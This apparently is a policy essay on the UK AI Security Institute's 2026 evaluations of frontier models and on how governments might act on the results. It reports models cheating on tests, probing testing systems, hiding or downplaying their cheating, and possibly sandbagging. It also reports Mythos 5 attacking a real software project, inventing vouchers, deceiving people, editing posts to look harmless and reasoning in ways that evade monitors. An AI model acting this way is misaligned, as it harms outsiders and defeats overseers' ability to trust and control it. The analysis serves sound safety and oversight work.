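A model can get a high score without the ability the test is supposed to measure. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as using a shortcut that breaks the rules or goes outside the scope of the task. All five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models that AISI examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that weren't the target, and probed the testing software in case it leaked the answer.

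GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations*. Each model made 475 runs, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), so GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in about 67 runs and Mythos Preview in about 37. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others. AISI thinks the details of training affect cheating more than capability does.

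In the most striking case, the testers had accidentally made a task impossible. The model kept trying to complete it and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

Asking the models whether they had cheated didn't work well, because they often didn't mention it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their reasoning helped only somewhat, because they often cheated without writing anything about it, or wrote about whether an action was cheating and then took it anyway.

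To check for cheating, AISI has another AI model review every step of each run, and has people read transcripts before it publishes a result. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated its published scores. The reviewing model can miss cases, so the reported cheating rates are minimums. Testers may also lack time for these checks just before a launch. Cheating significantly disrupted a test of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit evaluator.

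### Models that recognise a test or hold back

Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. A model could also look less capable by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. This would be most worrying if the model did it only when it recognised that it was being tested.

A model may have little difficulty recognising a test. In April 2026, AISI reported putting the open-source agent OpenClaw in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one operator, and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

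Testers can remove such clues and scan transcripts for signs that a model suspects a test. They can then compare its behaviour in runs with and without those signs. But a model may suspect a test without writing it down, so finding no signs doesn't rule out suspicion.

Detecting deliberate failure is harder still. AISI has confirmed that models can subtly underperform when told to, but by December 2025 it had not caught any model doing so intentionally without being told to during its tests. It tried two kinds of detector, one that reads the model's output and one, called a probe, that looks for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. Probes worked well on small models at all levels of difficulty, while the output readers did worse as the tasks got harder. Both were less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

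A model's deliberate mistake can look just like a genuine one. The detectors also rely on probes, which need access to the model's internals, and developers seldom give outsiders that access. A government that can only read a model's output should be more cautious about treating a low score as reassuring.

### Leaked answers

Solutions to public hacking challenges are often online, so a model may have seen them in training or find them during the test. A high score then reflects memory or search skills rather than hacking ability. AISI guards against exposure in training mainly by writing private tasks. If a model did much better on public tasks than on private ones of the same difficulty, testers would have good reason to suspect it had seen or found the public solutions.

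The AI Security Institute (AISI) often leaves internet access on to make a test realistic, since real attackers have it, even though this lets a model look up answers. This choice was also part of the background to Mythos 5's attack on a real software project in July 2026, as AISI disclosed.

*Agent in a Bottle* describes a compromise in which agents could use the internet only through a proxy, a gateway that recorded their requests and blocked sites likely to contain answers. The researchers assumed that the blocklist had missed some sites, so they also had an AI judge audit every run for signs that answers had leaked. Testers can do the same without losing much realism, though someone still has to check the judge's work.

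### Weak elicitation

The most common reason for a misleadingly low score is that the testers didn't bring out the model's full ability. AISI measured this effect by spending two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model. The model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, although the model hadn't changed. The best scaffold also needed only about 13% as many tokens as an unimproved one to reach a 25% success rate.

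Testers can check a low score in three ways. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the test stopped too early. If the transcripts contain many refusals or failed commands, the testers should fix those and run the test again. A second team with a different scaffold can show how much the result depends on the first team's choices. A low score that passes all three checks does not prove that the model lacks an ability, but it is much better evidence than a score that nobody tried to raise.

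### What has changed since December 2025

AISI mostly shared its results with government and companies before it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report drew on two years of tests and covered models released up to October 2025, but its cyber results are already badly out of date.

| Measure | Trends Report, December 2025 | Later result |
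|---|---|---|
| Time for the length of cyber tasks to double | About 8 months | 4.7 months (estimate from February 2026), with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 above that trend |
| Expert-level cyber tasks | First model to complete any, in 2025 | Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time (April 2026) |
| Cyber ranges | Low success after the first of nine flags in one range | One model completed both of AISI's main ranges (May 2026) |
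| Lag of open models behind closed ones | 4 to 8 months, from outside data on general ability | 4 to 7 months on cyber (July 2026) |

The estimate of 4.7 months doesn't depend on any single model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's data on software tasks gave a similar figure of 4.2 months. But the tests are becoming too easy. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest narrow tasks on every attempt, even with only 2.5 million tokens, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. AISI can no longer use those tasks to tell how much better the next model is. It has been building harder ranges with active defences, and by December 2026 it was also testing models on a network with no deliberately planted way in.

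The December report's other findings are harder to update. People without a scientific background had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus when they used AI than when they had only the internet. Models' success rate on simplified self-replication tasks, such as obtaining computing power, rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025, though they struggled with the later stages of copying themselves and staying in place. An expert needed more than seven hours to defeat one developer's safeguards against biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for a model released six months earlier.

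AISI doesn't seem to have published a newer comparison between models and PhD holders in biology. It has good reasons to publish less in this field, since the details could help someone make a weapon, and it also withheld its biology results for o1. As a result, outsiders can follow the hacking risk from month to month but have to judge the biological risk from year-old figures.

AISI's newer work also examines what models do without being told to. In September 2026, AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack corrupts a piece of software to reach the people who use it. This kind of test needs a different design because the instructions must leave the model free to misbehave without inviting it to. The simulation must also be convincing enough that the model acts as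 it would outside a test.

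## Keeping dangerous tests contained

Testing a model for dangerous abilities can itself cause harm. To find out the worst a model can do, an evaluator takes the strongest model available, has its filters switched off, gives it hacking tools and leaves it to work for hours. Few customers could assemble this combination. The model may also need internet access if the test is meant to match what a real attacker could do. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), written after accidents in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests, concludes that the test environment is "part of the threat model, not neutral test apparatus". AISI had its own accident in the same month.

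### The incident of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-5.6 Sol took both of its actions in one of its 35 runs. Mythos 5 took the others in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions were also part of a single sustained effort by one agent. One in five is therefore a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this from a clean start.

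In that sustained effort, Mythos 5 mistook an unconnected open-source project for part of the exercise and tried to get malicious code into it. It invented people to vouch for the code and wrote to real people to persuade them to run it. When someone objected in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The project's maintainer refused the code. The programmer Willison (2026) describes a diagram from AISI's technical report showing that a suspicious member of the public opened the code in an isolated environment, and that the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it concedes that several of these attempts failed narrowly and because people were vigilant.

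On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. Later that day AISI cut off all users' access to the models it had been testing and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*.

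The response was quick, but the hour is counted from the alert, not from when the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed the activity only because general monitoring picked up odd traffic. An agent that used only ordinary connections might have continued for longer.

AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, before it told the public. They worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had dealt with, and AISI contacted other affected parties itself. According to Cyber Daily, AISI published its account on 4 August, one week after the alert.

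### Why it happened

Most of the causes AISI named were its own choices. It gave agents open internet access by default in its cyber tests so they could download tools. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time. Its instructions did not tell agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going out of bounds, but other agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

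Willison was most surprised that AISI had put no limits on the agents' network access. He found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given that the developers' filters were also off. AISI defends these settings as common practice in the field. They may have been, but AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except hacking tests, where an unrestricted model could do the most damage.

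AISI also had a recent warning. On 21 July, according to its publications list, it released its study of cheating, in which a model given an impossible task had tried to get into AISI's own systems. Four days later, AISI's agents again had open internet access and, in some runs, a task that appeared to have no permitted solution.

### Would clearer instructions have been enough?

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied this question for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier progress. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue while another program imitated the internet, so that nothing could reach the outside world.

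With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 kept attacking in all 25 attempts. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25. Explicit limits would therefore have helped a lot, and they might work better in the original instructions than in a summary. But a 12% failure rate is far too high when the attacks could affect real people.

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, it often said the attack would harm a real person, yet it attacked when it resumed the task. It also gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it took a settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favored the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call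 this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, but they did not have the training records to confirm it.

Mythos 5 seems to be an extreme case. In Anthropic's own analysis, reported by Kumari, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. AISI also put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 8% or fewer.

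Anthropic's newer models did much better in those scenarios, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because the model stated in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning made-up results. A tester cannot assume from these figures that the next model will be safer to test. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

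### What AISI changed

In August AISI promised tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring that could flag or block actions, and a review of how it designs evaluations, with new checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. It also began auditing old tests for similar behaviour and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by the time of its technical report, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

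AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had made the changes. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made them with help from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its testing. The British government had gone about two months without its most demanding hacking tests while developers kept releasing new models. A tester that takes shortcuts on containment may lose far more testing time than it saves.

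The changes have not eliminated mistakes in setting up tests. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that in the tests whose results AISI published on 1 December, a fault in the simulated network's router gave OpenAI's models an easier start than AISI had intended. There is no sign that this fault let the models reach outsiders, but better checks are supposed to catch configuration errors like this one in high-risk tests.

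AISI has also asked METR, the non-profit evaluator, for an independent review. In August the two were still working out its scope. By 23 October, when AISI published its analysis of Mythos 5, it was giving METR the transcripts and relevant access. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December.

### A procedure for other testing bodies

The first decision is how much internet access a test needs. In an open letter with 499 signatures, scientists including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio ask organisations to keep models with hacking abilities offline by default, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). The drawback is that offline tests are less realistic.

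Developers and testers have several options between an open internet connection and none. OpenAI now gives its most advanced models a stored copy of the web during training, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. The US testing centre, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommend a strict list of permitted addresses, reached through a monitored gateway. This is one of ten voluntary practices they published on 16 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A gateway that let AISI's agents download their tools but blocked new accounts, messages and uploads would have prevented most of what happened in July.

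Testers also have to check that the restrictions work. Anthropic found that its models had reached real systems from tests that were supposed to be offline, because a partner had mistakenly left the environment connected. OpenAI's models escaped from some isolated machines when the company told them to try. A testing body should probe each environment from the inside before a run, and should repeat its decision about network access for each new generation of models, which AISI failed to do.

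The run then has to be monitored, which people can't do alone because GPT-6 Astra's median run in the December tests took 42.6 hours. Usually, another AI model reads the agent's actions and reasoning. But reasoning that wrongly describes a real target as simulated can mislead this monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, for this reason, Anthropic's monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents. The problem may be getting worse, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

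Live monitoring should therefore cover network traffic as well as the model's words. The American practices also suggest canaries, harmless markers that raise an alarm if an agent accesses something off limits, and recommend testing the monitors with attacks before relying on them.

Before the run, a person or a trusted program should solve the task by the intended route, using the same prompt, tools and network settings that the model will have. This confirms that the task is possible. An impossible task produces a meaningless score, and AISI suspects that a model is more likely to look for a forbidden route when it can't find a permitted one. The prompt should state what is out of bounds, but the 3 attacks in 25 show why that can't be the main protection.

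Stop rules are easier to follow if testers write them before there are results they could lose by stopping. A run should end automatically if the agent contacts a real person or an unlisted address, if it tampers with a monitor, or if a monitor fails. Under the American practices, operators should also preserve the evidence, confirm that logging and shutdown work before restarting, and resume only once senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. In a government institute, a named official has to sign off on the decision to resume.

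The institute should also record how it configured each run. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a hypothetical evaluator that discovers a fault after three months and has to work out which tests it affected. The evaluator can search for those tests if it kept good records, but may otherwise have to reread every transcript.

Testers also need a plan for disclosure, because the people affected may not know that anything has happened. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic reached after its incidents had not noticed the intrusion. AISI's response is a good model. It contained the activity, briefed the national cyber authority, warned the people affected, and then published. It took a week from detection to publication, which is a reasonable target, although testers should warn anyone still in danger within hours.

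### Who answers for a government tester?

AISI investigated its own incident with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, which is also part of government, and Anthropic, whose model was the main subject. METR is independent, but it is reviewing AISI at AISI's invitation and on terms the two agreed. This is more scrutiny than most organisations volunteer for, but none of these bodies could have forced AISI to disclose something it wanted to hide.

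Parliament could press harder, but the Commons business committee spent much of that summer waiting for AISI to confirm a meeting. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, ministers announced in October that AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department would develop ways to respond to incidents involving AI agents. They also announced amendments to a cyber security bill on reporting and reviewing serious incidents. It isn't clear whether the new duties would apply to AISI itself. They should, since a government can hardly expect developers to accept rules that exempt its own laboratory.

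Liability is also unsettled. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets people in Britain sue a government department for its staff's negligence. Someone harmed by an AISI test would have to show that the staff owed them a duty of care and breached it. That may be difficult for a stranger harmed over the internet, especially if the loss was purely financial. The developer might share the blame for how its model behaved, although AISI would have chosen the test settings.

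AISI's frankness about its mistakes would help such a claimant, so fear of lawsuits could make it less frank in its next report. The government could largely solve this problem by promising to compensate outsiders without requiring them to prove fault, which should cost little if containment works. Ministers have gone only part of the way, with October plans that include working out how to support people affected by incidents with AI agents, according to The Tribune.

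It is unclear whether Canada's institute, CAISI, has its own containment rules. Its July 2026 blog post covered disclosure, not how to stop a test from harming outsiders. CAISI has needed such rules less than AISI has, because it does not appear to have tested a frontier model alone. It will need them more if it uses its promised C$50 million to evaluate models itself. It could start from the American practices, and it has good reason to ask AISI for more detailed rules because Canada and the UK agreed in October to coordinate evaluations. CAISI should publish its rules before its first high-risk test, while they are still easy to change.

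## Turning test results into government decisions

When AISI finds a dangerous fault in a model, it can tell the developer, the security agencies and ministers, but none of them has to act. So far, developers have fixed some safeguards and ministers have warned the likely victims. The company still decides whether to release a model.

### What developers do with a finding

The developer needs to get the test results first and in the most detail, because only the developer can fix the model before release. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, though that total doesn't show how many the developers fixed.

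In the best-documented fix, Anthropic restructured its safeguard system after government testers got past its filters. The AI Security Institute notes that OpenAI has also published an account of working with the same testers to find and fix weaknesses. Both companies want to look responsive, but they would gain little by inventing flaws in their own products.

AISI's experts have also found some safeguards much harder to bypass than before, but developers had their own reasons to improve them, so the improvement isn't all due to AISI.

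There seems to be no public case of an AISI finding delaying or stopping a release. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 even though AISI had found ways round the model's safeguards. Developers do hold models back, but on their own judgment. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's own safety standards. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), such decisions may go to an internal advisory group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

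On 30 November, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had prompted the delay, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* AISI's results may have privately influenced some decisions like this one. But a company that delays a model voluntarily can end the delay if a competitor's launch puts it at a disadvantage.

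### What the rest of government does with it

Security agencies contribute to AISI's tests and use the results. According to the House of Lords Library, the head of MI5, the domestic security service, said in October 2025 that MI5, GCHQ and AISI should be thinking about AI systems that escape human control. Most of what AISI tells the agencies is presumably secret. The public sees the results only when an agency issues a warning, as the National Cyber Security Centre did about GPT-6.2 Astra.

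Ministers have mostly used findings to warn and protect potential victims. In April 2026, AISI found that Mythos was substantially better at hacking than any model it had tested before. On 15 April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told business leaders in an open letter that AI models were becoming able to do work that "previously required rare expertise", as Computer Weekly reported. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) cites AISI's result to explain the letter. Anthropic's own announcement might have prompted a letter even without that result.

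The government has also worked on its own defences. By October its staff had used frontier models to find more than 400 flaws in public sector software, which they then patched, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Patching is a sensible response for a government that can't keep a model off the market but can tell a hospital to update its computers. It works less well against threats that software updates can't fix, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen.

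The route by which AISI's findings reach regulators is the least visible. There doesn't seem to be a published procedure for passing findings to them or for recording what they do next. The Straits Times reported that the Bank of England warned about frontier models in late November, so at least one regulator is following the subject. It isn't clear whether AISI's tests informed that warning.

### What to publish

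AISI publishes reports on named models and the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The trends report will appear regularly and is not meant to make policy recommendations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI withholds details that could help an attacker or spoil later tests.

In July 2026, Canada's CAISI proposed a reasonable compromise, which was to be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous data sets and successful tricks for beating safeguards ("selective disclosure"). The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the proposal.

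AISI's work on biology shows how to inform policymakers about a safeguard's limits without giving attackers instructions. According to its list of publications, AISI reported in October that filtering dangerous material out of training data protects downloadable protein models, but that further training may undo the protection.

In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) calls for consistent checks against public safety benchmarks that people can interpret. Taylor set up the US testing centre and now runs the company Axiomatic AI. Public benchmarks would let outsiders check a government's conclusions, but a benchmark published in full would soon end up in training data. A tester can avoid most of this problem by publishing the method, the scores and a few sample questions, and keeping the other questions private.

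Some findings are too dangerous to publish right away. In early December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some encryption. They told the US government immediately, consulted it on what to publish and when, and kept their methods secret, according to ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*. Delaying publication is justified while people replace the affected encryption, but other governments whose systems depend on it have good reason to want the warning the US received.

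AISI also has to consider whether developers will keep sharing their models if it publishes embarrassing results. The evidence from 2026 is fairly encouraging. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra early after AISI had published its findings on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks. Anthropic did the same with Mythos 5.2 after AISI had described Mythos 5's attack on a real software project. These two cases can't show what AISI left out to keep the companies cooperative, but they suggest that it could be franker without losing access.

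A fixed timetable for publishing findings would help. Security researchers often give a software company a set period, commonly 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish it. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre have explored how far such practices suit AI safeguards. Under a similar rule, a developer would know in advance when AISI would publish, and the two wouldn't have to negotiate over each finding.

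### The letter of 29 November

When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, frontier AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* In September, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked him in the Commons about the Anthropic model withheld from AISI. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

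Parliament was also pressing the government to decide what to do. In a letter of 4 September, published by UK Parliament, a committee chair asked whether voluntary commitments from developers were still sufficient. On 13 October, AISI and senior officials gave evidence to the Commons business committee. Its chair, Liam Byrne, said afterwards that the officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act", according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

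AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham their four-page letter about six weeks later. They made several judgments:

- Companies are using AI to build their next models, and this trend is accelerating.
- It is "highly uncertain" how far the trend will go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement.
- Signs of such self-improvement may appear only after it has begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*.
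- Current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and there is no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

From this the directors concluded, again with high uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control them. They wrote that nobody has good evidence that safety techniques will work on much stronger systems, though they did not claim to have evidence that the techniques will fail. If the signs of self-improvement do come late, a government that waits for proof will act too late, so it should decide beforehand which earlier signs would be enough to act on.

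The letter probably reached the prime minister because three years of testing had given AISI credibility. It also helped that, days earlier, a cyberattack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions.

On 30 November, Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons' specialist committees. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he said the speed and nature of the attack indicated the use of AI tools, and that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He also admitted that he had needed persuading to give the AI minister a seat in the Cabinet, and said he was now "extremely relieved" to have done so.

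Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter that afternoon. Publishing it was good for public debate, but it was the prime minister's choice, so AISI's next warning may stay private if it is less convenient.

Burnham announced his AI Cabinet Committee the same day. Cabinet committees are groups of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government, so this one can settle arguments between departments and tell them to act on AISI's warnings, but it can't give orders to Anthropic. 10 Downing Street said the committee's job is to unlock AI's opportunities as well as to manage the technology safely. The announcement didn't specify any test result that would require the committee to meet, or set a deadline for it to respond.

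The other domestic measures announced that day were again mostly about defence. Burnham ordered an investigation of the attack and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. He asked developers to be transparent and to work with AISI on new standards and a planned international agreement, the Manchester Compact.

### From measuring models to advising developers

In September, Burnham promised at the United Nations to work towards principles and standards for the most capable AI systems. The AI Security Institute (AISI) began work on expectations for developers in October. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out the practices and controls that AISI thinks developers most urgently need. AISI argues that progress has outpaced several existing ways of managing risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model.

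The government had described safety processes for developers in 2023, but the newer paper draws on three years of testing. The paper also changes AISI's role. A tester can report that a safeguard failed after seven hours and, once there is an agreed practice, can also say that the developer should have done better.

AISI says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hopes the practices could later inform formal technical standards. Developers can therefore ignore them for now, but government buyers could soon write them into contracts, and courts could soon consider them when deciding whether a company had been careless.

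An outside standard is useful because developers now write their own, including capability thresholds that they can later change. Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In 2024, METR found that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to help develop biological weapons.

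### Canada's shorter record

CAISI's office is in the minister's department, so it has a short formal route to the minister. Its research takes longer to reach the minister than this suggests, because outside researchers do most of the work, then CAISI's office interprets it and officials brief the minister.

No public decision by a Canadian minister seems to be based on a CAISI finding. The closest case is CAISI's review of OpenAI's protocols after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The minister, Evan Solomon, had a clear question and a company under pressure, and CAISI was writing him a report, but there is no obvious public sign of what he decided after reading it. CAISI has argued for openness about evaluations, so publishing the report's conclusions, without personal information, would be a good start.

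### What a decision rule needs

France's AI institute, INESIA, advises evaluators to ask before a test what decision it will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. Neither the UK nor Canada has published answers to those questions for frontier models. The voluntary agreement between the White House and leading American developers has a similar gap. It includes internal controls and outside auditors, but the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* points out that it leaves unclear when and how the government may intervene.

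A decision rule would link test results to government decisions through a threshold set in advance, a named person who decides, a deadline and a remedy. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a version that Anthropic has proposed in a draft bill for the US Congress. The threshold is a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which could ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

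The draft specifies who decides and what they can do, but its threshold is hard to apply. A test can show that a model broke into a simulated network in a third of its attempts, but not that the real-world damage would exceed $1 billion. In Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, the cybersecurity executive Pankit Desai makes a related objection to Amodei's later proposals, arguing that nobody can enforce a block above a capability threshold while the measures of capability are still in development. This problem is more serious for self-improvement, which is difficult to measure, than for hacking, where success is easier to check. A government could start with hacking and add other risks as the tests improve.

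### One finding, with and without a rule

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in ten days. An AISI expert spends five hours finding a way past its safeguards. The model then breaks into a simulated hospital network in 6 of 20 attempts.

Suppose also that ministers have set a threshold. A model crosses it if an expert can defeat its safeguards in under 20 hours and it then completes the hospital test more than 10% of the time, even after allowing for chance. With 6 successes in 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 54%. The whole interval is above 10%, so this model crosses the threshold. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the success rate would still be 30%, but the interval would start at about 7% and AISI would have to run more attempts. The threshold therefore has to specify how to allow for chance as well as the success rate.

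| Day | Today | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AISI tells the developer and briefs the National Cyber Security Centre | AISI does the same and alerts the named minister |
| 3 | The developer blocks the trick AISI used, but may lack time to fix the wider weakness | AISI's full report is due, and the developer can start preparing a reply |
| 7 | A minister may telephone the company | The minister must allow the release, limit it to vetted customers, or delay it for up to 30 days |
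| 10 | The developer releases the model if it wants to | The developer follows the minister's decision, and AISI tests any repair |
| 24 | AISI may publish its findings | The minister has published the decision and the reasons for it |

The rule also has to cover what happens if the minister misses the deadline. If the release went ahead automatically, the minister could avoid blame by doing nothing, but if it stayed blocked indefinitely, the minister's inaction would amount to a ban. An automatic 14-day delay, after which the developer could release the model, would put pressure on both the minister and the developer.

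Some delays would turn out to be mistakes, because a simulated hospital may be easier to attack than a real one. Defenders would then have to wait for a useful tool, which is a reason to keep delays short and allow limited releases. The rule would also have to be law, since a developer that expected a delay could otherwise stop showing its models to AISI.

### Does testing give false assurance?

Critics argue that tests without consequences make products look safer than they are. *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (University of Oxford, 2024) reports that 25 leading experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, asked governments to require rigorous risk assessments "with enforceable consequences" instead of relying on voluntary evaluations. They also wanted developers to be required to show that their systems can't cause harm.

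A peer complained about the release of Fable 5 because AISI had found weaknesses when it tested the model. The government correctly replied that AISI had tested the model, but that supports the critics, since the complaint was based on the test's results. AISI doesn't certify models as safe, but a hospital manager who hears that AISI has tested one could easily assume that it passed.

Ending the tests would make matters worse, because developers would still release their models and cite their own evaluations but would hear about fewer faults. The letter from AISI's directors alarmed the prime minister, so AISI's work has not made ministers complacent lately.

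AISI could remove much of the false assurance without a new law by publishing, on the day of each release, a list of the serious weaknesses it found that the developer has not fixed. The list would leave out how to exploit them. A developer might withdraw from testing to avoid such a list, but its customers could then ask why. Publishing a warning is still a poor substitute for delaying the release when a weakness could kill people.

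## Legal powers: what an overseer needs and what UK law provides

A government needs a legal power to delay a dangerous release, and nobody in the UK has one that covers frontier models as such. The European Union has most of the powers an overseer could want, and California, New York and Illinois have some of them.

### Seven powers and the problem each one solves

A government that wants to oversee frontier models could ask its parliament for seven powers:

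- Demanding information means requiring a developer to hand over material such as internal test results, and punishing false answers. AISI can only ask, so on some important questions it relies on figures that companies choose to share.
- Testing before release means that a developer must let the overseer examine each new model for a set period before launch, with the safeguards off if necessary. A voluntary tester can lose its access, as AISI did in September 2026.
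- Requiring incident reports means setting a deadline for disclosing serious harm and perhaps near misses. Neal Swaelens of Manifold Security told Infosecurity Magazine that months passed before anyone detected and disclosed what an OpenAI agent had done in Australia's Medicare portal.
- Ordering independent audits means making a developer let an outside firm check whether it follows its own safety policy. A test can show that a model has weak safeguards, but not that the company skipped its own review.
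- Protecting whistleblowers means barring a developer from punishing staff who report dangers. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, citing AI companies' failure to "act responsibly", according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. People who would rather raise the alarm and keep their jobs need legal protection.
- Stopping or recalling a model means ordering a developer to delay, restrict or withdraw it. AISI lacked this power when Anthropic released Fable 5.
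- Imposing penalties gives the other six their force, because a company that faces no fine can treat a legal duty as a request.

The powers depend on one another. A minister who could stop a release but not demand information would have to guess when to stop one. Some powers also burden developers more than others. An honest company loses little by reporting incidents or not retaliating against whistleblowers, but a compulsory test can delay a product and a stop order can shut the company out of a market.

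### Where these powers exist

The table shows the position in December 2026. The UK column covers powers over frontier models themselves, not over particular uses of them.

| Power | UK | EU, under the AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | No | Yes | Partly: developers must publish safety frameworks |
| Test before release | No, voluntary only | Partly: developers must test, and the European Commission can run its own evaluations | No government testing |
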